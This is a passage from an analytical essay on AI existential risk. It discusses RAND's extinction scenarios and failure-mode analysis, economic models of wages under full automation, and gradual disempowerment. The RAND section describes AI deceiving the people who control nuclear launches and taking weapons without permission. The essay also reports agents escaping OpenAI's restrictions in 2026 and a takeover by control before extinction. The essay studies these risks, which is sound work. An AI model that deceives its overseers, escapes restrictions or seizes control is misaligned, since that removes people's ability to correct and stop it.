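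No experiment can test the whole claim. A year without extinction hardly counts against it, and if it came true, nobody would be left to record it. The same is true of the claim that a large nuclear war would end civilisation, so scientists study that claim in parts, working out how much soot would rise, how far temperatures would fall and which crops would fail. The claim about AI can also be studied in parts. For example, the hypothesis that an AI agent will never work its way around restrictions unless a person tells it to is testable, and the events of 2026 falsified it. Tests of whether systems can deceive their overseers or copy themselves give a rough answer to his question about the danger zone.

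Andreessen's two objections also conflict. He says the claim contradicts itself, yet he asks for a test of it, which would be pointless unless the claim could turn out to be true.

People who argue about this in public seem to disagree mainly over matters that evidence could help with. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyze what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They collected 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, paired them, and looked for where the arguments in each pair conflicted. About 40% of the basic disagreements were over cause and effect, 26% over forecasts, 19% over present facts and 11% over values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether superintelligence will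 arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and the method can only find disagreements in what people said or clearly implied. Still, only six of the optimists' chains of reasoning relied on Andreessen's argument that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it doesn't evolve. Ten relied on the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence any time soon, which is much easier to test.

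### Why killing everyone is difficult

AI researcher Andrew Ng responded to the statement in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). He respected many of the signatories but wanted a conversation about realistic risks. His bafflement was reasonable, since the statement includes no explanation of how AI would kill everyone.

Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and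 too widely scattered. This hypothesis could at least be tested, as Andreessen had asked, since one convincing scenario would refute it.

They counted only complete human extinction, which excluded the collapse of civilisation and even the death of nearly everyone. They also examined only whether an AI could kill people, not whether it would want to.

**Nuclear war.** The team considered a government that puts AI into its chain of command, an AI that deceives the people who can order a launch, and an AI that takes control of weapons without permission. They then assumed that all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads went off. Some people would probably still survive, because there are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did. The team found no plausible way for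 AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

**Engineered disease.** A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. Vermeer and his colleagues thought an engineered disease could probably come closer to killing everyone it reached. But isolated communities would shut themselves off, and an AI would have to find a way to reach them. By then, the workers who keep power stations and data centres running would be dead or in hiding, so the AI might well stop working before it could finish. The team could not decide whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

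**Deliberate change of the climate.** Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because survivors could move towards the poles. But a secret industrial effort to release huge amounts of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the RAND team as calling this "a true extinction threat" that could disprove their hypothesis. The team added that it was unclear what AI would contribute. The effort would also have to go unnoticed for a long time, although scientists constantly measure the atmosphere.

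In each case, an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, such as factories, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to survive without people to maintain it. The team thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

They were also cautious because they had studied each threat separately, while a determined attacker could combine them, so that one disaster killed people whom another had missed. A small surviving population would also be very vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Much the same caution applies to other causes of extinction. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review, the Earth has been through cataclysms that might wipe people out if they happened now.

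Vermeer recommended fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better disease monitoring and more research on AI safety, all of which would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened human existence. He did not conclude that governments should halt AI development, since he thought people valued its benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain danger.

### What the RAND study leaves out

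The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It asked why an AI much cleverer than the researchers would limit itself to three methods they had thought of. This is a fair point about superintelligence, but it gives critics nothing specific to examine, which was Andreessen's complaint.

Its other, more substantial argument is that an AI could first take control with relatively few deaths, and then have as long as it liked to do whatever it wanted with the people left. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million people.

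One commenter objected that this changes the question, because RAND had set out to study extinction, not conquest. But control makes extinction easier by removing the obstacles RAND relied on most, such as the need to hide and the resistance of survivors. The Dutch example is less helpful than it seems, because the Netherlands surrendered to one power while others went on fighting, and it was free again within five years. To keep control, an AI would have to defeat or outlast everyone who might come to the rescue, including other AIs.

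RAND's finding that extinction would have to be intentional also depends on the kind of AI one has in mind. It is convincing for the three scenarios, in which an AI attacks a world that people still run. It doesn't cover the possibility that Christiano and Greenblatt discuss, in which machines have already taken over and their industry makes the Earth uninhabitable as an unintended by-product. But that possibility requires machines that can run an entire economy by themselves, so the need to survive without human maintainers is a serious obstacle there too. This need may be the most reassuring item on RAND's list for now, but it would be much less reassuring if robots could build and repair power stations.

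Other RAND researchers have since called for emergency plans for cases where human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous system (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). This does not conflict with the earlier study, because an incident can be catastrophic and still fall far short of killing everyone.

### From an accident to an existential catastrophe

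That October, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) published a broader analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They borrow the idea of failure modes from engineering, where people examine a machine by asking how each part could break and what would happen next. They consider three possible outcomes, without giving a probability for any of them: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment.

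They also start from several kinds of failure. A system might pursue the wrong goal, a person might use a well-behaved system to do harm, an organisation might be careless, or competition might push several organisations into risks that none would take alone.

In the routes that involve a disaster, the harm must pass through several stages. Something dangerous happens and has serious effects in the world. The effects spread, and attempts to stop them fail. Civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and attempts to preserve or rebuild what matters also fail. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence. An AI's brilliant exam results, or even a financial crash it caused, would be little evidence of whether the survivors of a global disaster could recover.

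The RAND study is mostly about the last stages, while most work on alignment is about the first. The evidence is also much stronger for the early stages. In 2026, agents that escaped OpenAI's restrictions did something dangerous that had real effects outside the company before people stopped them. No AI has reached the later stages, so beliefs about them are based on other disasters and on calculations like RAND's.

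Whether people could stop the next incident depends on how fast their defences improve compared with the systems they are defending against. Sienicki and Sienicki write this as a gap:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do at time *t* that has serious consequences, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The gap widens if *C*<sub>AI</sub> grows faster than *C*<sub>control</sub>. A widening gap alone doesn't prove danger, because the defences may have had spare capacity. Even a gap that stays the same may already be too wide.

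The formula is only shorthand, as they admit, since neither quantity has an agreed unit. Subtracting one from the other is meaningless until someone measures both on the same scale. That might be possible for a particular danger. For example, an evaluator could compare the minutes an AI agent needs to break into a network with the minutes defenders need to notice and cut it off.

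## Economic models of wages when machines can do all work

The RAND team asked whether an AI could kill everyone by attacking them. People could lose their economic value without any attack, if machines became a cheaper way to get work done. Ricardo explained this fear with one capitalist's accounts, and Leontief with horses. Economists now study it with models of whole economies, which differ mainly in what they assume will stay scarce once machines can do all work.

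### From exposed jobs to tasks

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of machine-learning experts, they judged 70 occupations by hand, then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 702. They estimated what computers might become able to do, not what employers would choose to do, and they did not model wages or new jobs. Many people nevertheless took the result as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

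They also treated each occupation as a single unit. Software can take over an accountant's bookkeeping and leave more time for advising clients. When economists working for the OECD looked at the tasks within each job in 2016, they estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk.

In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model of the economy, firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation pushes wages down by displacing workers from tasks they used to do. Cheaper goods and new tasks, which kept people in work after earlier inventions, push wages up. Wages rise overall if these two effects outweigh the displacement.

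A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one. If it costs only slightly less than the person it replaces, the worker loses the task but hardly anyone gets richer. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies".

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a task model to develop three scenarios for how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude.

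| In 2030, compared with an economy without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in office, sales, professional and management jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

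The average wage rises even in the extreme scenario, because AI makes electricians and builders scarce compared with everything else. But this result depends on how quickly the economy can add machines, buildings and other capital. In that scenario, the average wage ends up 9.2% lower than it would have been without AI if capital is slow to expand, and 30.1% higher if investors supply as much capital as anyone wants at the usual return.

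The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. It also leaves out weak demand. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that people who lose their jobs buy less, which could cause further damage.

New tasks have helped workers before, but nobody knows which ones AI will create for people, as Acemoglu acknowledges in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* Under full automation, machines could do the new tasks as well. In a talk published as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He thinks it did so during a period when the supply of human labour limited economic output.

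### A wage formula for full automation

Suppose that machines can do everything a worker can. A simple way to write this is:

*Y* = *A* *K*<sup>*a*</sup> (*L* + *R*)<sup>1 − *a*</sup>

*Y* is output and *A* is the level of technology. *K* is ordinary capital, such as factories, roads and power lines. *L* is human labour and *R* is machine labour, measured in the number of people it could replace. The formula adds *L* and *R* because employers can use either to do the same work. The exponent *a* is the share of income that goes to the owners of ordinary capital.

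In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

*w* = (1 − *a*) *A* (*K* / (*L* + *R*))<sup>*a*</sup>

The wage therefore depends on technology and on how much capital there is per worker, counting the machines as workers.

Suppose *a* is 0.3 and machines raise total labour tenfold while the number of people stays the same. If capital doesn't grow, the wage roughly halves (10<sup>−0.3</sup> ≈ 0.5), while output grows about fivefold. If capital also grows tenfold, each worker has as much equipment as before and the wage doesn't fall. Better technology could also keep the wage from falling without more capital, but *A* would have to double.

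Human workers' share of income falls from 70% to 7% in both cases, because people now do only a tenth of the work. The labour share is therefore a poor measure of whether workers have become poorer, since it can fall by nine-tenths while the wage does not change.

Machines that can do all work can also build factories, so capital need not stay fixed for long. Whether wages fall therefore depends on timing and on whether production needs anything machines cannot make more of.

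### Korinek and Suh's race

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) looked at the timing by breaking jobs down into very small tasks and ranking these by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. Hardly any tasks are new at this level of detail. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did before.

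The outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult the tasks in human work can be. If there is no limit, machines may never run out of tasks to learn. A limit is plausible, though, because the human brain has finite computing power, and in that case machines eventually learn every task.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, but never all | Rise about as fast as output, at roughly 2% a year |
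| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages collapse before machines can do everything because people crowd into the tasks that remain. In the simulations, machines start with 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital, while people have the other 39% and one unit of labour. A unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labour. There is about three times as much capital per machine task as labour per human task, so labour is scarce and well paid. If the machines' share rose to 82% of tasks and no capital were added, these two amounts would be equal. Past that point, some people would have to compete with machines for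 the same tasks, and the wage would drop to what a unit of capital earns.

Korinek and Suh's figures imply that the wage falls to about 64% below its starting level. In the baseline AGI scenario, it stays there while the economy grows 18% a year. In the bout-of-automation scenario, labor becomes scarce again once investors have built enough machines for the automated tasks.

Workers therefore gain from automation as long as investment keeps up with it. Slowing automation in the AGI scenarios would raise wages but reduce output by a growing amount. When Korinek and Suh also assume that AI speeds up research, wages rise along with other kinds of income.

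The result is much worse when the model includes something that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals. If its owners receive 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even under business as usual, where some tasks always remain for people. These dates are illustrative, not a forecast, but they show how much the hopeful scenario depends on being able to expand everything except labour.

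### Wages below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett of the research organisation Epoch AI uses the same problem to argue that wages might eventually be too low to live on. Barnett adds land to the usual formula. If labour receives 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%, then a tenfold increase in both labour and capital on the same land lowers the wage by about 21%, and a thousandfold increase halves it.

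Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But he doubts that technology can improve forever. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He expects that once progress slows, the economy will return to something like the world before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept pushing wages down to subsistence.

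In that world wages had a floor. If they fell too low, workers starved, and the survivors could then demand more. Machines that replace people remove this floor, because wages can then fall to the cost of running a machine. If a machine can do a person's work using less energy than the person gets from food, the person's wage may not buy enough food. Growing numbers of machines could also make food more expensive by competing for land.

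Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His reasoning about the very long run is fairly strong, since it assumes only that technology has a limit and that something stays scarce. That reasoning gives much less support to the 20-year figure. For the near future, his argument depends on AI multiplying faster than things like railways, which take years to plan and build. He admits that this argument is imprecise, because AI would also help to build railways and improve technology.

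### Pay tied to the price of computing

Restrepo, who is now at Yale, reached a less gloomy conclusion about wages, though his title doesn't suggest it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work at some finite cost, and that the amount of computing power will keep growing without limit. No employer would then pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same work:

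highest possible wage = price of computing × amount of computing needed for the work

Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour, and the computing needed to do an hour of that work costs $120. If that cost halves every two years, it does not affect the translator's pay for the first four years. After that, it drops below $30 and pay has to fall with it, to at most $3.75 an hour after ten years and about 12 cents after twenty. A long period in which AI has no effect on someone's pay is therefore weak evidence about their future pay.

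The example overstates the danger by assuming that the translator's rent and groceries cost as much as before. Suppose programmers find a way to do every kind of work with half as much computing. Each unit of computing can then produce twice as many goods and is worth twice as many, so the ceiling on what a wage can buy stays the same. But if they find a way to do this only for translation, the ceiling for translators roughly halves.

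In Restrepo's model, the price of computing in terms of goods falls at first but then settles above zero, because computers always have other useful work they could do. An hour of human work frees a computer to do some of that other work. Total wages never drop below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing things the old way. They would earn at least as much there as they did before AGI. So if the economy already uses everyone efficiently, they must add at least that much to output outside the zone.

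This guarantee covers workers as a group, not each worker. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo admits that the proof fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. In the earlier example, where capital stayed fixed and the wage halved, workers could have kept their old wage only by taking the old factories with them. But the owners of those factories could earn five times as much by staying in the AGI economy.

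Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly about land and energy. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both, while Barnett expects them to run short in the end. Barnett is probably right about the very distant future, but people alive today have more reason to care about how long cheaper energy and better farming can delay the shortage.

They agree about the labour share, which Restrepo expects to approach zero. He cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and a human brain 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. By those estimates, today's computers together match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. He also cites an estimate that computing could one day reach 10<sup>54</sup> operations a second, far more than eight billion brains combined. However, comparisons with the brain are a poor guide to any particular job,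 because a computer can add two numbers in a single operation, while Korinek and Suh think a brain probably needs the equivalent of billions.

How painful automation is for workers depends on what limits it. If computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually, workers have time to move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, wages for a skill can drop suddenly when someone writes a program that does the last of its tasks still done by people.

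Restrepo's title refers to people no longer being needed. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy hardly anyone would notice, even if those workers had been earning more than people do now.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply to these worries is that comparative advantage will always leave people some work. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 reports or answer 20 customer calls, while an hour of a person's work can produce one report or answer one call. The person should answer calls, because each call the AI answers means five fewer reports, while each call the person answers means only one fewer.

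If an hour of computing costs $2, the AI can answer a call for 10 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents for an hour spent answering one. Specialising has helped the person, who could earn only 2 cents by writing a report, but 10 cents an hour is too little to live on. As Barnett notes, the principle of comparative advantage is compatible with wages at any level above zero.

Economists who find comparative advantage more reassuring can answer that computing may not be that cheap. If an hour of computing were worth $400 because it could otherwise help to cure a disease, a person who answered a call would save $20 of computing and could earn up to that much, which is Restrepo's ceiling. People would earn a living wage because computing was expensive, and its price depends on how quickly firms build more of it.

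The principle also does not guarantee that people will keep any essential work. Restrepo considers an economy where AI does some of the essential tasks and people do the rest. As computing grows, AI's output keeps rising while people's output stays the same, so it soon becomes worthwhile to have AI do people's tasks too. Similarly, when a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country often makes both goods and sets their prices.

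### Bottlenecks and human service

Full automation is an assumption, and many economists think the economy is a long way from it. If a building project needs ten weeks of design and then ten weeks of construction, making design instant only halves the total time. Construction is then the bottleneck, and it becomes more valuable as everything around it gets cheaper. This is why wages for work outside offices rise by a third in the extreme scenario for 2030. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, call such tasks weak links and argue that they limit the explosive growth some people expect from AI.

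Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in what AI can do is already happening. They still consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Faster growth would require firms to automate the whole economy quickly, including its messy jobs, and customers to keep spending heavily on what machines make instead of on human company or scarce materials. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

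Bottleneck work protects wages only until firms automate it. Restrepo defines it as work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy or food. It becomes more valuable as the economy grows, so firms have more and more reason to automate it, and in his model they eventually automate all of it.

Machines may leave people the work that the economy can grow without. His examples include crafts, hospitality and live performance. These jobs might survive for ever, but he argues that they can't pay more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. He applies this even to work that seems to need a human touch, asking whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that knew them perfectly and never got tired, or keep a sick child away from a better AI doctor.

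The example of the doctor is persuasive because parents want the child to recover and care much less about who provides the treatment. The same reasoning is less convincing for a priest, a judge or a football player, because some people want a human in those roles however well a machine would perform. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even when machines could technically do everything.

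Even a small share of spending could provide a large total income for human workers. If people spent 5% of their income on services performed by humans and the economy became twenty times as large, that spending would equal the whole of today's output. This assumes that people keep spending the same share as they get richer. The money could also be divided very unequally, with a few famous performers earning most of it.

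### Acemoglu's low estimate

Acemoglu himself expects much smaller changes. In Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, he estimated AI's productivity gain by multiplying the share of the economy that AI affects by the cost savings there. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both calculations.

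| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The gap arises because moderately higher figures in each row multiply into a very different answer. After allowing for extra investment, Acemoglu expected AI to raise GDP by 1.1 to 1.6% in total over the decade.

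So far the national figures look more like his. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work done by June, found that AI's effect on overall productivity still appeared small. They attributed the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Frey, whose 2013 estimate alarmed many people, is now also sceptical about growth. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a measure showing that labour productivity grew by just 0.2% in a year, after removing the effect of working people and machines harder.

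But Acemoglu took his figures from research on early chatbots and similar tools. Today's AI agents can do far more, so his estimate that AI can affect 20% of work looks too low. His estimate of how much of that work firms find worth automating looks more accurate, since Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Firms may just need more time. Korinek and colleagues think the data so far cannot rule out any of their three scenarios, which barely differ before 2028.

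The formula also works only for small changes, so its estimate is not evidence about wages under full automation. If AI could do all work at no cost, every figure in the formula except labour's share would be 100%, and the formula would give a one-time gain of about 54%, but output could keep growing for as long as people kept building machines.

Slow growth is not necessarily good for workers either. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI is only moderately productive but mostly replaces people, displaced workers are slow to find new jobs, and capital is hard to expand. In this case, GDP in 2030 is 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers lose income equal to 4.3% of GDP. Compensating office and professional workers alone for their losses would take 84% of the economy's gain.

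### Wages and income

Barnett doesn't expect people to starve even if wages fall below subsistence, because people can live on dividends, benefits or charity. In the later *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off. The three founded the company Mechanize to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

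In the example where wages halved, output grew fivefold. A tax of about 7.5% on the income of those who own the machines and other capital would raise enough to restore workers' old income.

Even without a tax, a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth as much as before. Tabarrok (2026) stresses this in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, using the extreme scenario for 2030. In that scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45% while GDP rises by a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. But total pay in office, sales and professional jobs falls by 31%. To make up for that loss, the government would have to transfer about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for compensation on that scale after a technological change.

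Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic. Over ten years, many accountants would retire and young people would train as nurses instead. Governments could also move taxes from wages to consumption. If workers account for 45% of consumption, each dollar of tax moved this way saves them 55 cents. That helps while wages are still a large share of income, but if they fell to 7%, there would be little wage tax left to cut.

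He also cites cases where governments quickly found large sums. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid about 5% of GDP to compensate slave owners after abolition. The British payment shows that a state can afford such sums, but it went to people with property and influence, and the people they had enslaved got nothing.

Another approach is to spread ownership before wages fall. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers changes to both the taxation and the ownership of capital. People who live on their wages would need someone to give them an income or a share of ownership, and they could no longer get either by threatening to stop work.

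## How people could lose power and standing without being killed

Workers who can refuse to work can win social and political rights as well as higher pay. Rulers have extended schooling, legal protection and the vote partly because they needed people to produce goods, pay taxes and fight. If machines met these needs instead, people might lose their influence even if nobody attacked them and every machine did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people could lose influence this way, gradually and permanently.

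### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, and call an economy or government aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think today's institutions are fairly well aligned, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't run without people, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

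Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it, mostly for their own benefit, and the customer can pay them mainly because she does work that somebody wants. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so people's wishes determine most of what the economy produces. If AI took over the work, customers would stop earning wages, and firms would produce for whoever had money instead.

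States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive government. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated police force would remove that check, and good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

Culture, including beliefs, customs and art, has needed people to sustain it. Harmful ideas can last a long time, but an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves could sustain such an idea even if it harmed people. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models,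 and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

For each of these systems, Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome and an extreme one.

| | What it needs from people now | Milder outcome | Extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | People live well, but most activity serves the needs of AI systems | Machines outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities |
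| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and consent | Elections continue, but AI systems write and carry out most policy | Governments treat people as a nuisance or a security risk |
| Culture | Creators and audiences | Human art thrives in a niche | AI systems spread ideas that harm people, who can neither follow nor influence them |

The milder outcome might be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose communities are marginal in the states that govern them.

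All of this could happen without an AI that wants power. A firm in which a person approves every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind one that doesn't. People who expect AI to take over a skill stop learning it, which leaves employers with even fewer alternatives to AI.

### How one loss leads to another

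Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. But companies can also weaken these checks by spending money to influence policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies that profit from replacing people would have a similar reason to lobby, and success would give them more money to lobby with.

Some remedies also protect people in one way but weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people escape poverty but come to depend on the government, which now relies much less on their taxes. Suppose it raises £90 of every £100 from ordinary citizens and £10 from AI companies. If half the citizens refuse to pay, it loses £45. If AI companies pay the £90 and citizens the £10, the same protest costs it only £5, and it can respond by stopping the protesters' payments.

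Kulveit returns to this point in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, complaining that people keep finding the solution in whichever system is not under discussion. They trust the state to redistribute income, then trust democratic values to restrain the state, then hope for an economic or political answer to changes in values. He grants that each reply is reasonable on its own but thinks they fail together, because the same cause weakens every system at once.

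This is a good answer to anyone who relies on a single safeguard, but it doesn't explain why the harmful effects should outweigh the helpful ones, because the same connections can spread repairs as well as damage. Citizens who still have votes can use them to protect their incomes, and secure incomes make it easier to defend the vote. The argument therefore depends on competition being strong enough to overcome such efforts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, argues that the paper is too abstract to establish this and asks for concrete cases in which companies or states would have a strong incentive to harm people, for example by no longer growing food.

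### The intelligence curse

The Intelligence Curse (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. Many rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of on taxes from their citizens, do little for ordinary people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on any government or company that can earn its income without human workers.

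One argument is that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Schools, roads and fair courts pay for themselves by making citizens more productive. In this argument, that return disappears once AI replaces people's work. Parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to fund the school.

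Oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler from the 1970s onwards. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

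Some writers on AI overlook these differences. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to do so, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is very hard to reconcile with Oman's record. Its proposal to pass the tax early is more sensible, since citizens have more influence over tax law while the government still needs them.

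Eibl and Hertog attribute the contrast to fear of revolt, which led Oman's rulers to win support by providing public services. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives in to threats can later return to repression, and that surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

Norway was protected instead by the stable democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. They take Norway as proof that good government can break the curse, but they doubt that many countries could copy it quickly.

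The evidence from oil states therefore supports a weaker claim than the word "curse" suggests: income that doesn't depend on citizens lets rulers neglect them, but politics determines whether they do. Oil states also still depend on their citizens in other ways. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and both countries need people to staff their offices and armed forces. Full automation would remove these needs as well. AI also won't run out, so a government funded by it would have less reason than an oil state to develop other industries.

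*AI Risk and the Resource Curse* proposes making AI available to everyone. This would help people who can use it productively, but access doesn't restore bargaining power, because a translator with a free AI system is no harder to replace than one without.

### Kasirzadeh's two kinds of existential risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" risk. In the second, many smaller disruptions slowly weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

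Her main scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. For example, AI-written lies might destroy trust in elections and job losses might empty the treasury before a cyberattack shuts down the power grid. A trusted government with money could cope, but this one might not.

Kasirzadeh recalls that in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton called his worries different from Timnit Gebru's concerns about bias and similar harms, which he did not consider existentially serious. On the accumulative view, some of those harms could be early parts of an existential catastrophe, so work to reduce them might also reduce existential risk.

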